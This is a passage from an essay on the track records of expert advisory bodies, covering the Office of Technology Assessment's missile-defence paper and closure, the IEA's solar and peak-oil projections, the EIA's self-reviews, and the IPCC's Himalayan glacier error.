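Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, explained why planners hoped to hit missiles while their engines were still burning. A large missile might carry ten warheads, and a single hit during the first three minutes would make all ten fall far short of the United States. After that, the defenders would have to find the warheads among many decoys. But the Soviet Union could shorten the burn. Studies for the Defense Department had shown that a missile of about the same size, with a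 quarter less payload, could burn out in under a minute, while still inside the atmosphere, where some beams cannot penetrate. The Soviets could also attack the defenders' satellites, build more missiles, or send bombs by aircraft or ship.

Carter judged the prospect of a successful defence "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation" or of national policy. He separately discussed more modest aims, such as protecting some American missiles in their silos, and wrote that their value depended largely on one's view of nuclear strategy. He admitted that the designs were too vague for the detailed analysis engineers had given earlier systems, and he based his conclusions on general features of the weapons that he did not expect to change.

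In June 1984 the Defense Department asked the office to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons sent the paper and the department's criticisms to three outsiders: Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate whose work had led to the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former undersecretary of defense. They praised the paper and advised Gibbons not to withdraw it, and it stayed in print. Warner complained that none of the three sympathized with missile defence and that Townes had publicly opposed the programme. Kent had also helped with the paper, according to Carter's acknowledgements.

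Warner had a stronger case about procedure. Carter had written a "background paper", a type of publication that needed neither an advisory panel nor the board's approval. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend without asking the board. Board members received it on a Monday in April. Larry Pressler, one of the two senators who had asked for its publication, released it the next day, and on Wednesday Gibbons, the office's director, read long passages aloud to a Senate committee. The preface explained that a background paper was not a full assessment, but commentators soon cited it as the office's official verdict, which was understandable after Gibbons's reading.

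The office had asked both parties to trust it because of its panels, reviews and two-party board, but it went without most of them on the most partisan subject it ever studied. That doesn't make Carter's physics wrong, and because Pressler was a Republican, the paper is unlikely to have been a Democratic plot.

Critics also accused the office of giving away secrets. According to Warner, an Army official told Carter and his manager that the draft contained sensitive material controlled by other departments, and they published it without those departments' clearance. Carter wrote that well-known physics was enough to explain the subject and that classified details would have added little. The FBI did not investigate, and Kunkle writes that the charges "did not hold up".

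In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment published a full study of missile defence, with Carter on its advisory panel. It was more balanced than his paper but still gave supporters little hope. *SDI* (1988), a third report, concluded that the system would at best stop "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles, according to The New Atlantis. Democrats used it to argue for a smaller programme. Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, called the office's work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted".

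The Clinton administration ended the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1993 without a working defence in space, which is what Carter's paper would lead one to expect. This doesn't prove him right, because the Soviet Union had collapsed by then, removing much of the reason for the programme. But his critics cannot point to a failed prediction, and the Trump administration's plan for a missile shield called Golden Dome has revived the argument.

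### The case against the office

In his 1980 book *Fat City*, the journalist Donald Lambro called the office's studies "duplicative, frequently shoddy, not altogether objective, and often ignored". He thought they reflected Kennedy's interests and opinions, a reasonable suspicion about the early years. Democrats had complaints as well. Jim Sasser, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that set the office's budget, said in 1979 that colleagues kept telling him its reports were gathering dust in a warehouse.

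The complaint about speed was fair. Reports commonly took 18 months to two years, and Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, said they often came well after Congress had made its decision. Julie Gorte, a former staff member, replied that the office dealt with "termites in the basement", not wolves at the door. That is a good defence of a study of electricity markets or dementia, where Congress will face the same questions for decades, but it doesn't help a legislator who has to vote next month.

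Critics were less justified in saying that other agencies did the same work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions quickly, mostly from published material, and one person who had worked both there and at the office said that the Service used to consider a two-week project major. The General Accounting Office mainly checked how existing programmes had performed. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, usually look for a consensus and make recommendations. But the charge had some basis. Kunkle points out that the office became more like the Congressional Research Service as it gave up Daddario's early warnings and became a service for committees.

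Critics could argue that the office was biased without showing that anyone had been dishonest. Democrats controlled the House from the office's founding until 1995, so they chaired every House committee that could request a study. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) quotes Jon Peha, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who found it unsurprising that the minority party suspected bias under these conditions. Even a report that weighed every option fairly might address a question that only one party wanted studied. Panels could also be lopsided. By Warner's count, opponents of the Strategic Defense Initiative outnumbered its supporters by about four to one on the panel for the 1985 study.

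Yet Warner did not propose closing the office. He wrote that it performed "an important function" and that its quality controls seemed as careful as those of Congress's other research agencies. His ten recommended reforms would have required the board to approve every publication, allowed advisory panels to add dissenting comments, and let a department that had supplied information publish a reply in the same volume. These changes would have dealt with much of what went wrong in 1984.

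Defenders could also point to results. In 1983 the office reviewed the research on lie detectors and found no scientific case for using them to screen staff. Five years later Congress strictly limited their use by employers. In 1994 the office examined a plan by the Social Security Administration to spend more than $1 billion on computers. The New Atlantis reports that Congress saved several hundred million dollars by following options from that study, which would be as much as the office cost in a decade.

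### The votes of 1995

In November 1994 Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress for the first time in 40 years, after promising in their campaign to cut Congress's own spending. The office was easy to cut because it was small. Its permanent staff could not exceed 143, and its budget for the 1995 fiscal year was $21.3 million by the Congressional Research Service's count, or about 1% of what Congress spent on itself. The House committee's spending bill for the 1996 fiscal year included no money for the office.

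Several Republicans objected to the closure. Amo Houghton of New York proposed cutting the office's budget to $15 million and moving the office into the Congressional Research Service. Henry Hyde of Illinois, a prominent conservative, supported him and said that Congress needed "an objective, scholarly source of information". Curt Weldon of Pennsylvania, who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, called the closure shortsighted. In the Senate, Charles Grassley of Iowa, who had sat on the office's board since 1987, said that without it Congress would have to rely on organizations with a stake in the programmes they were describing.

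On 21 June the House accepted Houghton's version by 228 votes to 201, as the American Institute of Physics' *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reported. The House then rejected adding it to the bill, by 214 to 213. Democrats protested that the Republican leadership had ignored two Democrats who were trying to vote. The leaders agreed to cancel the result, and the next day the House voted 220 to 204 to save the office.

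The reprieve was short. Connie Mack of Florida, who ran the Senate's subcommittee for the same bill, was determined to close the office. The Senate's appropriations committee also rejected the transfer, saying a merger would harm the Congressional Research Service. Sternberg reports in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* that negotiators from the two chambers agreed on 27 July to a final bill that gave the office no money to continue. The office closed on 29 September. President Clinton vetoed the bill four days later, but only because he thought Congress should not fund itself before the rest of the government. An identical bill became law in November.

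### Why it closed

Some of the office's veterans blame ideology for its closing. Granger Morgan, a former staff member, told Duffany for *Bring back the OTA* (2025) that it "got into trouble in part" over Star Wars. Republicans still remembered the dispute in December 2019, when one of their congressmen cited Warner's report at a hearing on whether to revive the office.

The timing doesn't fit very well with the idea that the dispute over Carter's paper led to the closure. The paper came out 11 years earlier, when Republicans controlled the Senate and the White House, and the office's budget still rose from $12.1 million in the 1982 fiscal year to $15.6 million in 1985. Blair, who worked there during the dispute, doubts that it was the main cause of the closure. Hyde and Weldon, neither of them a liberal, voted to keep the office.

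Blair puts more weight on symbolism and on a lack of users. Republicans wanted to show that they would cut Congress first, and closing the OTA let them abolish an entire agency while giving up almost nothing themselves. The much larger General Accounting Office lost 39% of its staff between 1992 and 1998, but closing a small office was easier to boast about. The symbolism explains the timing, but not why so few members fought back.

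The rules for requesting studies probably help explain why the office closed. It worked for committee chairs and senior members. When about a third of the members of Congress changed after the elections, many newcomers had never used the office, and some had hardly heard of it. Other members were unlikely to miss it because they could not have ordered a full assessment. These rules had kept requests under control and reassured the leaders of both parties, but they left the office with few supporters once those leaders had gone. Any AI office set up by a legislature could face the same danger.

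Bimber's argument helps explain why the office lasted so long and then closed so quickly. Because it was neutral, the two parties had little reason to attack it, and most members had no strong reason to defend it. Kunkle wrote in 1995 that the office had to avoid controversy to seem unbiased, and so risked being overlooked. Ideology still mattered, since it made Republican leaders less willing to listen to Houghton and Grassley. But with more users in both parties, the office might well have survived those leaders' dislike, as it had survived the Pentagon's in 1984.

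### What replaced it

At first Congress told members to ask the agencies that remained. In 2001 it gave the General Accounting Office up to $500,000 for a trial assessment, which produced a report on using fingerprints, face recognition and similar methods at the border. The agency, renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004, continued this work on a small scale. In 2019 it set up a separate science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 people to as many as 140.

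Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) counted 18 technology assessments by the GAO in 17 years, against nearly 750 publications by the OTA. This comparison understates the GAO's relative output, because the OTA's total includes background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings. The OTA was completing 15 to 20 full assessments a year in 1984, while the GAO told Duffany in September 2025 that it had published close to 40 since 2019, or about six a year. The GAO also publishes two-page explainers on topics such as AI agents, which address the old complaint about speed. In November 2024 it began a series on emerging technologies.

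The new team has no bipartisan board of legislators to oversee its studies. A 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration found that people disagreed about whether its work was as good as the old office's. Blair thinks it has not matched the old office's peer review or access to outside experts. The team is also vulnerable to budget cuts at the GAO, the much larger agency it belongs to. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting the GAO's budget by 49%, and the agency's head warned that this would force it to curtail investment in science and technology.

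Legislators have tried to revive the original office since it closed. Rush Holt, a physicist and New Jersey Democrat, made repeated attempts between 2001 and 2014, according to *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from Ralph Nader's Center for Study of Responsive Law. Senator Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, also supported giving the office $25 million a year. The closest attempt came in 2019, when the House voted to spend $6 million on restarting it. The final bill dropped that money and gave the GAO an extra $40 million, partly for science staff. Physics Today attributed the defeat largely to the 2019 review, which had recommended building up the existing agencies. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the reviewers had not evaluated a revival, because Congress had already spent years building up the GAO.

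Support has since narrowed. In 2019, a bill to revive and update the office, introduced by the California Democrat Mark Takano, had 51 co-sponsors, including one Republican. The next two versions had 31 and then 11, all of them Democrats. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million to restart the office (Takano, Beyer and colleagues, 2025). Later that year, Takano's staff said he would reintroduce his bill in the present Congress. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the main Republican supporter in recent years, does not plan to sponsor it this time.

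Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. The newest proposals would build on the existing agencies instead. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) describes a draft bill that would write the GAO's technology team into law. The commission's *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) describes another that would give Congress a science adviser with a small nonpartisan office. As of July 2026, no member of either chamber had introduced either draft.

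## The International Energy Agency: too low on solar power, disputed on peak oil

Every autumn, the International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes its *World Energy Outlook*, which projects the use of each fuel and technology decades ahead in thousands of figures that events can contradict. The Office of Technology Assessment seldom gave Congress such figures and instead listed options. Through the 2010s the IEA's projections for solar power were far too low, and environmentalists accused it of holding back clean energy. More recently, its loudest critics have been oil producers and American Republicans, who say it forecasts too early a peak in demand for fossil fuels.

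Industrial countries founded the agency in 1974, after Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States and some of its allies. Members agreed to keep emergency oil stocks and release them together in a crisis. The agency's 32 member governments now fund its work, and the United States pays the most. Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA*, put the American share at 14% of the budget, while Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026) puts it at about a quarter of the funding. The two figures may be shares of different totals, such as regular dues and total income.

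### How the agency builds its scenarios

The agency's staff begin with assumptions about population, economic growth and government policy. From these, a computer model calculates how much transport, heating, lighting and other services people will want, which fuels and machines will supply them, and how much carbon dioxide will result. The staff run the model several times with different policies, and each run is called a scenario.

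The IEA's Current Policies Scenario includes only laws and regulations already in place. It also reflects what the agency's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* calls a "cautious perspective" on how fast new technology spreads. The Stated Policies Scenario adds measures that governments have formally proposed but not yet adopted, if the agency thinks they are likely to happen. It doesn't assume that countries meet their aspirational targets, such as those in the Paris climate agreement. For the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario, the agency fixes warming in 2100 at 1.5°C and works backwards to find what would have to change.

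Anyone can check the IEA's Current Policies and Stated Policies figures against what the world built, if governments did roughly what the agency's staff assumed. The Net Zero scenario is not a prediction of what governments will do, so slow progress toward net zero can't show that it was wrong.

Until 2009 the agency's main scenario was the Reference Scenario, which assumed that policies would not change, much as Current Policies does now. From 2010 the agency gave most attention to a New Policies Scenario, which it renamed Stated Policies in 2019.

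### The solar record

Solar capacity, measured in gigawatts (GW), is the power that panels produce in full sun. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, though panels on average produce much less than their capacity. The table shows the capacity projected in the main scenario of each of four editions and the date when the world reached it.

| Edition | Solar capacity in the main scenario | When the world reached it | Years early |
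|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 244 GW by 2030 | 2016 | 14 |
| 2010 | 180 GW by 2024 | January 2015 | 9 |
| 2012 | just over 600 GW by 2035 | about 2019 | 16 |
| 2018 | about 2,500 GW by 2040 | about 2025 | 15 |

The Economist made the 2009 comparison in a 2024 article. The 2010 comparison comes from a 2015 report by Matthieu Metayer, Christian Breyer and Hans-Josef Fell. The target year for the 2010 edition has now passed, so its projection can be checked directly. At the end of 2024 the world had roughly 2,200 GW of solar panels, about twelve times that projection.

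Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, drew the best-known chart of these errors. It plots the solar capacity the world actually added each year against each edition's projection. Actual additions climb steeply, but nearly every projection starts at the latest actual figure and then stays flat or dips for decades.

The difference between flat and growing additions soon becomes enormous. At the end of 2012 the world had about 100 GW of solar capacity, of which it had added about 30 GW that year. If it had kept adding 30 GW a year, it would have had 400 GW by the end of 2022. But suppose that additions grow by a fraction g each year. Starting from a total K and yearly additions a, the total after n years is

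K + a(1 + g)((1 + g)ⁿ − 1)/g.

With K = 100, a = 30, g = 0.23 and n = 10, this gives about 1,200 GW, which is close to the world's actual capacity in 2022. The final year's additions are 238 GW, also about right. So a forecaster who knew the exact starting capacity but assumed steady building at the record pace would have been too low by a factor of three within ten years.

Underestimating how much solar will be built also leads to overestimating its cost. As a rough rule, solar panels become 20% cheaper each time the world's total capacity doubles, because manufacturers learn and factories grow. Growth from 100 GW to 400 GW is two doublings, which would cut the price by 36%, while growth from 100 GW to 1,200 GW is about 3.6 doublings, which would cut it by 55%. A model that projects too few panels therefore projects too high a price, which in turn lowers its projection of how many more will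 be built. Real costs fell even faster than this rule implies. The agency now estimates that the cost of solar power has fallen by 90% since 2010.

In 2009 a forecaster could reasonably have expected the solar boom to end, because solar power depended on subsidies in a few European countries and Spain had just cut its own sharply. Greenpeace's 2010 scenario came closer than the agency's, but Greenpeace campaigns for renewable energy and was describing the future it wanted, and one good match doesn't make it a better forecaster in general. The agency's flat projections are much harder to excuse in 2015 or 2018, when the same method had already been too low several times.

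The agency eventually changed its figures. In the 2020 edition it put the cost of solar power 20–50% below its estimate of the year before, mainly because its staff had revisited the interest rates that developers pay. By 2024 its main scenario had solar generation quadrupling by 2030 and becoming the largest source of electricity by 2033, according to *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024). It is too early to know whether these figures are right, but the criticism that the agency ignores solar power is no longer accurate.

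### Does calling it a scenario excuse the error?

The agency's usual defence is that it doesn't make forecasts in the *Outlook*. In 2025 it repeated that it presents several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". *The Limits to Growth* said the same about its computer runs. The defence is sound in principle, since solar panels built because of an unexpected subsidy don't show that the model was wrong.

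But this can excuse only the part of the error that came from policy. The agency also made factual assumptions about the cost of a solar panel in 2020 and the interest rate on a solar farm, and it got these wrong under policies it knew about. Its separate reports on renewable energy, which look about five years ahead and which it does call forecasts, were too low as well. In December 2022 the agency raised its five-year forecast for renewables by 30% in a single year, its largest upward revision until then.

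A defender could reply that governments kept strengthening their policies, so any scenario that assumed no policy changes was bound to come out low. This probably explains a good part of the gap, and it would have been useful to tell readers so. An agency that knows its main scenario is consistently biased can report the direction and rough size of its past errors.

The agency has also treated its scenarios as more or less likely when it suited the argument. In 2020 it dropped its Current Policies scenario because it found it "difficult to imagine" such a path prevailing. In 2025 it wrote that sustained growth in coal demand "appears highly unlikely". Both are judgements about probability, though neither includes a number. In September 2023 Fatih Birol, its executive director, wrote in the Financial Times that demand for coal, oil and gas was set to peak within the decade. He mentioned that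 this rested on current policy settings, but few readers would have concluded that he was describing a hypothetical case.

Most users need one set of numbers, so they choose a scenario and treat it as the forecast. S&P Global, which sells data to the energy industry, calls the earlier main scenario the agency's "base case". When the 2025 edition came out on 12 November, Fortune (2025) reported that demand for oil and coal was expected to peak around 2030. The same day, The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years* (2025) reported that demand would keep rising unless the world changed course. Each article described a scenario from the report and stated a condition, but their readers got opposite news about demand.

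The Irish Times also got the condition slightly wrong, because Current Policies doesn't describe a world that continues on its present course. Electric cars and solar panels are spreading quickly, and the agency pointed out that business as usual in those markets "would imply continuing the current process of change". To project rising oil demand until 2050, its staff had to assume that some of this change would slow down.

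If the agency gave each scenario a probability, readers would not have to guess which one it considered most likely. But its forecasts could then be scored for accuracy, and its member governments, which disagree about climate policy, might well object to being told how likely they were to keep their promises. Without probabilities, any critic can pick the scenario that is easiest to attack.

### The dispute over peak demand

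In 2020 the agency said it was too soon to declare a peak in oil or gas. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices, it projected that all three fossil fuels would peak under stated policies, with oil last, in the mid-2030s. By 2024 it projected that all three would peak before 2030. Evans and Nam report that in the 2025 edition, coal was at or near its peak and oil would peak around 2030, but gas would now keep growing until 2035.

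Critics see this as a series of wishful dates. The oil forecast can't have failed yet, because its date is 2030. Coal supports their criticism better, although they mention it less. The agency described coal as in structural decline in 2020, but the world burned a record amount in 2024. The IEA itself says that coal demand has grown 50% faster since 2019 than demand for gas, the next fastest-growing fossil fuel, and attributes this mainly to China.

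The International Energy Agency's low forecasts for solar power are little help in judging whether its date for peak oil is too early or too late. Solar panels make electricity, and very little of the world's oil goes into power stations. Demand for oil depends more on electric cars, aircraft, trucks and plastics. Coal does compete with solar power, but if total demand for electricity grows fast enough, both can increase together, as they have in China. The agency could therefore be too slow to predict the rise of solar power and too quick to predict the decline of fossil fuels.

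The two main scenarios stay close together for years. Under stated policies in the 2025 edition, oil demand levels off at 102 million barrels a day around 2030 and then slowly declines. Under current policies, demand grows from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 105 million in 2035 and 113 million in 2050, according to Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025). A gap of a few million barrels a day in the early 2030s is no larger than the effect of an ordinary recession. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) forecasts higher demand than either scenario, at 123 million barrels a day by mid-century.

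The war with Iran, which began early in 2026, has made the forecast harder to score. It disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Chapman (2026), in *Energy agency lowers world oil demand forecast for the year*, reported in October that the agency expected demand to fall by 2.6 million barrels a day in 2026 and to recover only partially in 2027, to 0.6% below its 2025 level. If demand never returns to that level, it will have peaked in 2025, and the agency will appear to have been right about a peak before 2030. But none of its earlier scenarios included the war, and a fall in demand caused by an oil shortage is very different from one caused by drivers choosing electric cars. A fair score would have to separate the two causes, even though the high prices of 2026 are also pushing people towards electric cars.

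### How the Current Policies Scenario came back

The Current Policies scenario last appeared in the 2019 edition, and for the next five years no scenario in the *Outlook* assumed that existing policies would stay unchanged. This was a gap, because governments do abandon plans, and an importer or a pension fund might reasonably want to know what happens if they do.

In 2025 the Trump administration pressed the agency to bring the scenario back. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the projections of a peak "nonsensical", according to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster. Evans and Nam quote a Politico report from that July about a "ratcheted-up US pressure campaign". Some Republicans complained that the agency's figures had discouraged investment in oil and gas. The agency said the scenario was worth revisiting now that the pandemic was over. Both the pressure and the end of the pandemic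 may have played a part, but the pandemic had been over for some time, and the scenario returned four months after the threats. The agency also placed it before Stated Policies in the report and data tables.

Some of its assumptions are severe. Evans and Nam's list includes Japan and South Korea failing to carry out their latest electricity plans, China abandoning its provincial targets for clean power, and electric cars never rising above their present low share of sales in India or the United States. Even with these assumptions, coal use falls and renewables become the largest source of energy before 2050.

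In its current-policies scenario, the agency assumes that the world will add about 540 GW of solar capacity a year until 2035, the same as today. The agency also assumed flat additions in the 2010s, as Hoekstra's chart shows. The assumption might prove right this time, because no industry can grow by 23% a year forever and many electricity grids have little room for new solar farms. The agency also openly presents it as a cautious case. Still, readers who welcomed the scenario as the realistic one were relying on the assumption with the worst record in the agency's history.

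OPEC called the change a "rendezvous with reality", according to Vietnam Star. In *The return of realism in global oil forecasts*, the National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA), an American think tank, praised the agency for restoring "much-needed realism". The NCEA had complained that the 2024 edition assumed throughout that countries would carry out their transition goals. The complaint was overstated, since the Stated Policies Scenario already left out aspirational targets. The Institute for Energy Research, another American think tank, blamed the early oil peak on the Announced Pledges Scenario, in which governments keep all their climate promises. But by 2024 the peak also appeared in the Stated Policies Scenario, which made far weaker assumptions. By contrast, Evans and Nam, who write for the climate website Carbon Brief, led their account of the 2025 edition with fossil fuels still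 being on track to peak. They described the Current Policies Scenario as a world in which other countries follow Trump.

Most of these critics have a stake in the answer. OPEC represents governments that depend on oil sales, and Wright founded and ran a fracking company. The Institute for Energy Research has taken money from ExxonMobil and from foundations linked to the Koch family, which owns oil refineries. Mark Mills, who directs the National Center for Energy Analytics, is also a fellow of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, whose donors have included oil companies. The other side has interests too. Carbon Brief gets much of its money from the European Climate Foundation, which works to lower emissions. Fell, one of the three people who checked the 2010 solar projection, is a former Green member of the German parliament and helped write the country's solar subsidy law. Readers can easily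 verify both his arithmetic on solar power and the critics' point about coal.

### The 2026 edition and the American threat to leave

Restoring the scenario did not satisfy Wright. In September 2026 he said at an event in New York that "we're either going to reform the IEA or we will leave", adding that he would much prefer reform. He wanted the agency to focus on its core mission and stop producing "scenarios that are more politically popular". The agency still listed the United States as a member when the new *Outlook* came out on 19 November. The IEA's *The Current Policies Scenario* (2026) shows that this edition again has a chapter on current policies.

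However, the agency still projected a peak in oil demand. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, found that the agency's main scenarios had changed little since 2025 despite the war, and that carbon dioxide emissions might already have peaked. Blum (2026), in *As attention spans move on from Iran and oil*, reported that the peak in oil demand was projected by 2030. OPEC had said in June that it saw no sign of a peak, according to Reuters' *OPEC sticks to robust oil demand outlook, sees no peak to 2050* (2026).

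The agency also added a new case, in which governments respond to the war by moving faster to electricity and using energy more efficiently. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*, oil demand in this case falls to 97 million barrels a day in 2035, against just over 101 million under stated policies, and to 85 million by 2050. The agency now has one case well below its usual main scenario and one well above it. This wider range is probably more honest than the 2024 edition's, in which demand peaked before 2030 in every scenario. It also gives the agency some protection, because almost any future will resemble one of its published cases.

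The threat from Washington makes the agency's motives harder to judge. If it raises its oil projections next year, people who trust it now may suspect it did so to keep its largest funder, and if it lowers them, Wright can say it refused to reform. The agency could answer either criticism more easily if it regularly published how past *Outlook* projections had turned out, but it does not.

### An agency that grades itself

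The US Energy Information Administration does have one. It is the statistical office of the Department of Energy, and the 1977 law that created the department lets it publish without approval from any other official. Its *Annual Energy Outlook* projects American energy use. The main projection, called the Reference case, generally assumes that current laws won't change, so tax credits expire on schedule.

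Every year or two, staff have published a retrospective review, much as some AI forecasters now grade their own predictions. For each quantity, such as the price of natural gas, they list every past edition's projection for each year beside the actual figure, and calculate the difference as a percentage of the actual figure. They then average the sizes of the errors, ignoring whether each projection was too high or too low. Otherwise, the errors from projections of 90 and 110 would cancel out when the actual figure was 100. To show bias, they separately count how often the projections were too high.

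Projections of total energy use are typically wrong by only a few percent, because buildings, cars and power stations last for decades, but oil and gas price projections are often wrong by tens of percent, and sometimes by much more. In the mid-2000s the office expected the United States to import growing amounts of liquefied natural gas. Drillers then learned to extract gas from shale, prices collapsed, and the country became the world's largest exporter of liquefied natural gas. The office's gas price projections were mostly too high for years afterwards.

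These reviews have been useful to outsiders. In 2017 Lynn Kaack, Jay Apt, Patrick McSharry and Granger Morgan, the former Office of Technology Assessment staff member, used the past errors to put a range around new projections. Their method requires only an accurate record of those errors. Suppose the errors in projections made five years ahead have had a standard deviation of 20%, and the office now projects a price of $5 in five years. If errors follow a bell curve, the price has about a two-thirds chance of falling between $4 and $6, and a 95% chance of falling between roughly $3 and $7. When the researchers tested the method on years they had left out of the calculation, it described the uncertainty better than the office's own high and low scenarios did.

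It is less clear that the reviews have protected the office's reputation. The office was also slow to see the growth of wind and solar power, and in 2015 Politico ran an article asking why the government's energy forecasts were so bad. The office responded in 2016 with a paper on its wind and solar projections. In it, the office pointed out that Congress had repeatedly extended tax credits that the Reference case assumed would end, and described improvements to its model. This defence resembles the International Energy Agency's argument about policy, but the office gave readers the figures to check how much of the error it explained.

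American conservatives have attacked the International Energy Agency much more than the Energy Information Administration. The latter's published reviews may have helped, but a simpler explanation is that its international projections showed the world using more oil until 2050, which gave people who favoured drilling little to complain about. Its openness did not protect it from the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce in 2025, when it lost about a third of its staff and dropped that year's international outlook. Those cuts fell on much of the government and had nothing to do with forecast errors, so they are poor evidence against publishing reviews.

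## The climate panel's Himalayan glacier error and the review that followed

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reports to governments on climate science. In one paragraph of its 2007 assessment, it said the Himalayan glaciers would very probably be gone by 2035. The date was badly wrong, and the panel could not reply that it had only described a scenario, as the International Energy Agency does about solar power. The paragraph did include the condition "if the present rate continues", but at that rate nearly all the ice would still be there in 2035.

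### How the panel writes its reports

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme, founded the panel in 1988. Every six or seven years, more than a thousand unpaid scientists assess published research for the panel, which does no research of its own. The scientists divide into three working groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways to cut emissions.

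Outside experts comment on the first draft of each chapter, and governments join them for the second. Review editors are supposed to make sure the authors take the comments seriously, but the lead authors make the final decisions. Government delegates and scientists then meet for several days to agree on a short Summary for Policymakers, line by line. The scientists can reject changes that contradict the full report. The process is slow, but a government that has approved every line will find it hard to disown the summary.

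The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), the review that followed the glacier error, counted more than 90,000 comments on the drafts of the 2007 assessment. The chapter on Asia received 1,553.

### The paragraph about 2035

In that chapter, the second working group wrote that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "and perhaps sooner is very high". In the next sentence, it wrote that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The two claims contradict each other, and the glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres.

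Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010) traced the error in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*. The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which relied on a 1999 story in the magazine New Scientist about an unpublished study by the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. The study gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. The date came from an interview, according to Vaughan (2010) in *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim*. The second sentence was probably miscopied from a 1996 paper about glaciers worldwide, which gave the date as 2350.

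Cogley and colleagues also calculated that the glaciers could vanish by 2035 only if they lost ice 25 times as fast after 1999 as they had between 1960 and 1999. At the earlier rate, they would have lost about 4% of their ice by 2035 and lasted some 900 years.

Six experts reviewed this part of the first draft, and none criticized it. On the second draft, David Saltz, an Israeli ecologist, spotted the contradiction: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The chapter's writers noted that they had "missed to clarify this one" and did not change the text. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University pointed them to papers showing that some glaciers in the Karakoram, at the western end of the range, were growing. They replied that they couldn't get hold of the papers. India's government objected to the "very drastic conclusion" in a draft of the Summary for Policymakers and asked that it be referenced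 or deleted. The claim did not appear in the final summary but stayed in the chapter.

The panel's glacier experts did not make the mistake. They were in the first working group, whose 45-page chapter on snow and ice was sound, according to RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists. One of them, the Austrian glaciologist Georg Kaser, discovered the error first. Kaser said he wrote to Murari Lal, a lead author of the Asia chapter, months before publication, but Lal said he received no letter. This account comes from the Daily Mail, via *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010), a post on the sceptical blog Climate Audit.

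### The admission and the stolen emails

The claim stood for more than two years. In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper by the geologist V.K. Raina, who saw no sign of rapid melting in the Himalayas. Rajendra Pachauri, the panel's chair, dismissed it as "voodoo science". According to Cogley and colleagues, Raina was wrong to suggest that the glaciers might be responding to the climate of 15,000 years ago. But he was right to doubt the claim of rapid melting. Journalists began to report the panel's error in December.

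In January 2010 New Scientist revealed that the date in the panel's report came from the magazine's own 1999 interview. Pachauri promised to examine the facts but added that "the science doesn't change", according to Sustainability Matters' *Glaciologist responds to doubts over Himalayan melt* (2010). In a statement on 20 January, the IPCC (2010) first defended a broader conclusion about shrinking glaciers, then conceded that the paragraph contained "poorly substantiated estimates" and expressed regret that the authors had not followed the rules on evidence. The InterAcademy Council later complained that the IPCC had issued the statement more than a month after the error was widely known, without saying whether there had been an error or whether it would print a correction.

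The glacier error came to light when climate scientists were already under attack. In November 2009, someone had stolen thousands of emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia and put them online. Critics picked out phrases that seemed to show scientists manipulating data, and the affair became known as Climategate. Many of the scientists had contributed to the panel's reports. Several investigations found no support for the accusations, according to Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists*, although a British inquiry faulted the researchers for not being open enough about their work.

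Anyone who suspected fraud because of the emails could now point to the glacier paragraph as well.

### What the 2010 review found

In March 2010 Pachauri and Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of the world's science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, chaired the 12-member committee. The United Nations Environment Programme, one of the panel's parent bodies, commissioned the review for $950,000, so the funding was not independent. But the committee heard from prominent critics, including the climate scientist John Christy, and took comments from more than 400 people. The committee, whose task did not include checking the climate science, reported that August.

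The committee thought the process had been successful overall, but it found that nobody had the authority to run the panel between its annual meetings. When the error became public, the working group responsible had disbanded, and the ten-person secretariat had no head of communications. The committee recommended creating an executive committee with three independent members, electing an executive director, and limiting the chair to one term.

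Some commentators wanted the panel to ban sources that were not peer-reviewed. The committee disagreed, because much of what is known about farming, adaptation and industry appears only in reports by governments, companies and charities. In the panel's 2001 assessment, journal articles made up 84% of the first working group's references but only 59% of the second's and 36% of the third's. The rules already told authors to check and label unpublished sources, but authors had often done neither.

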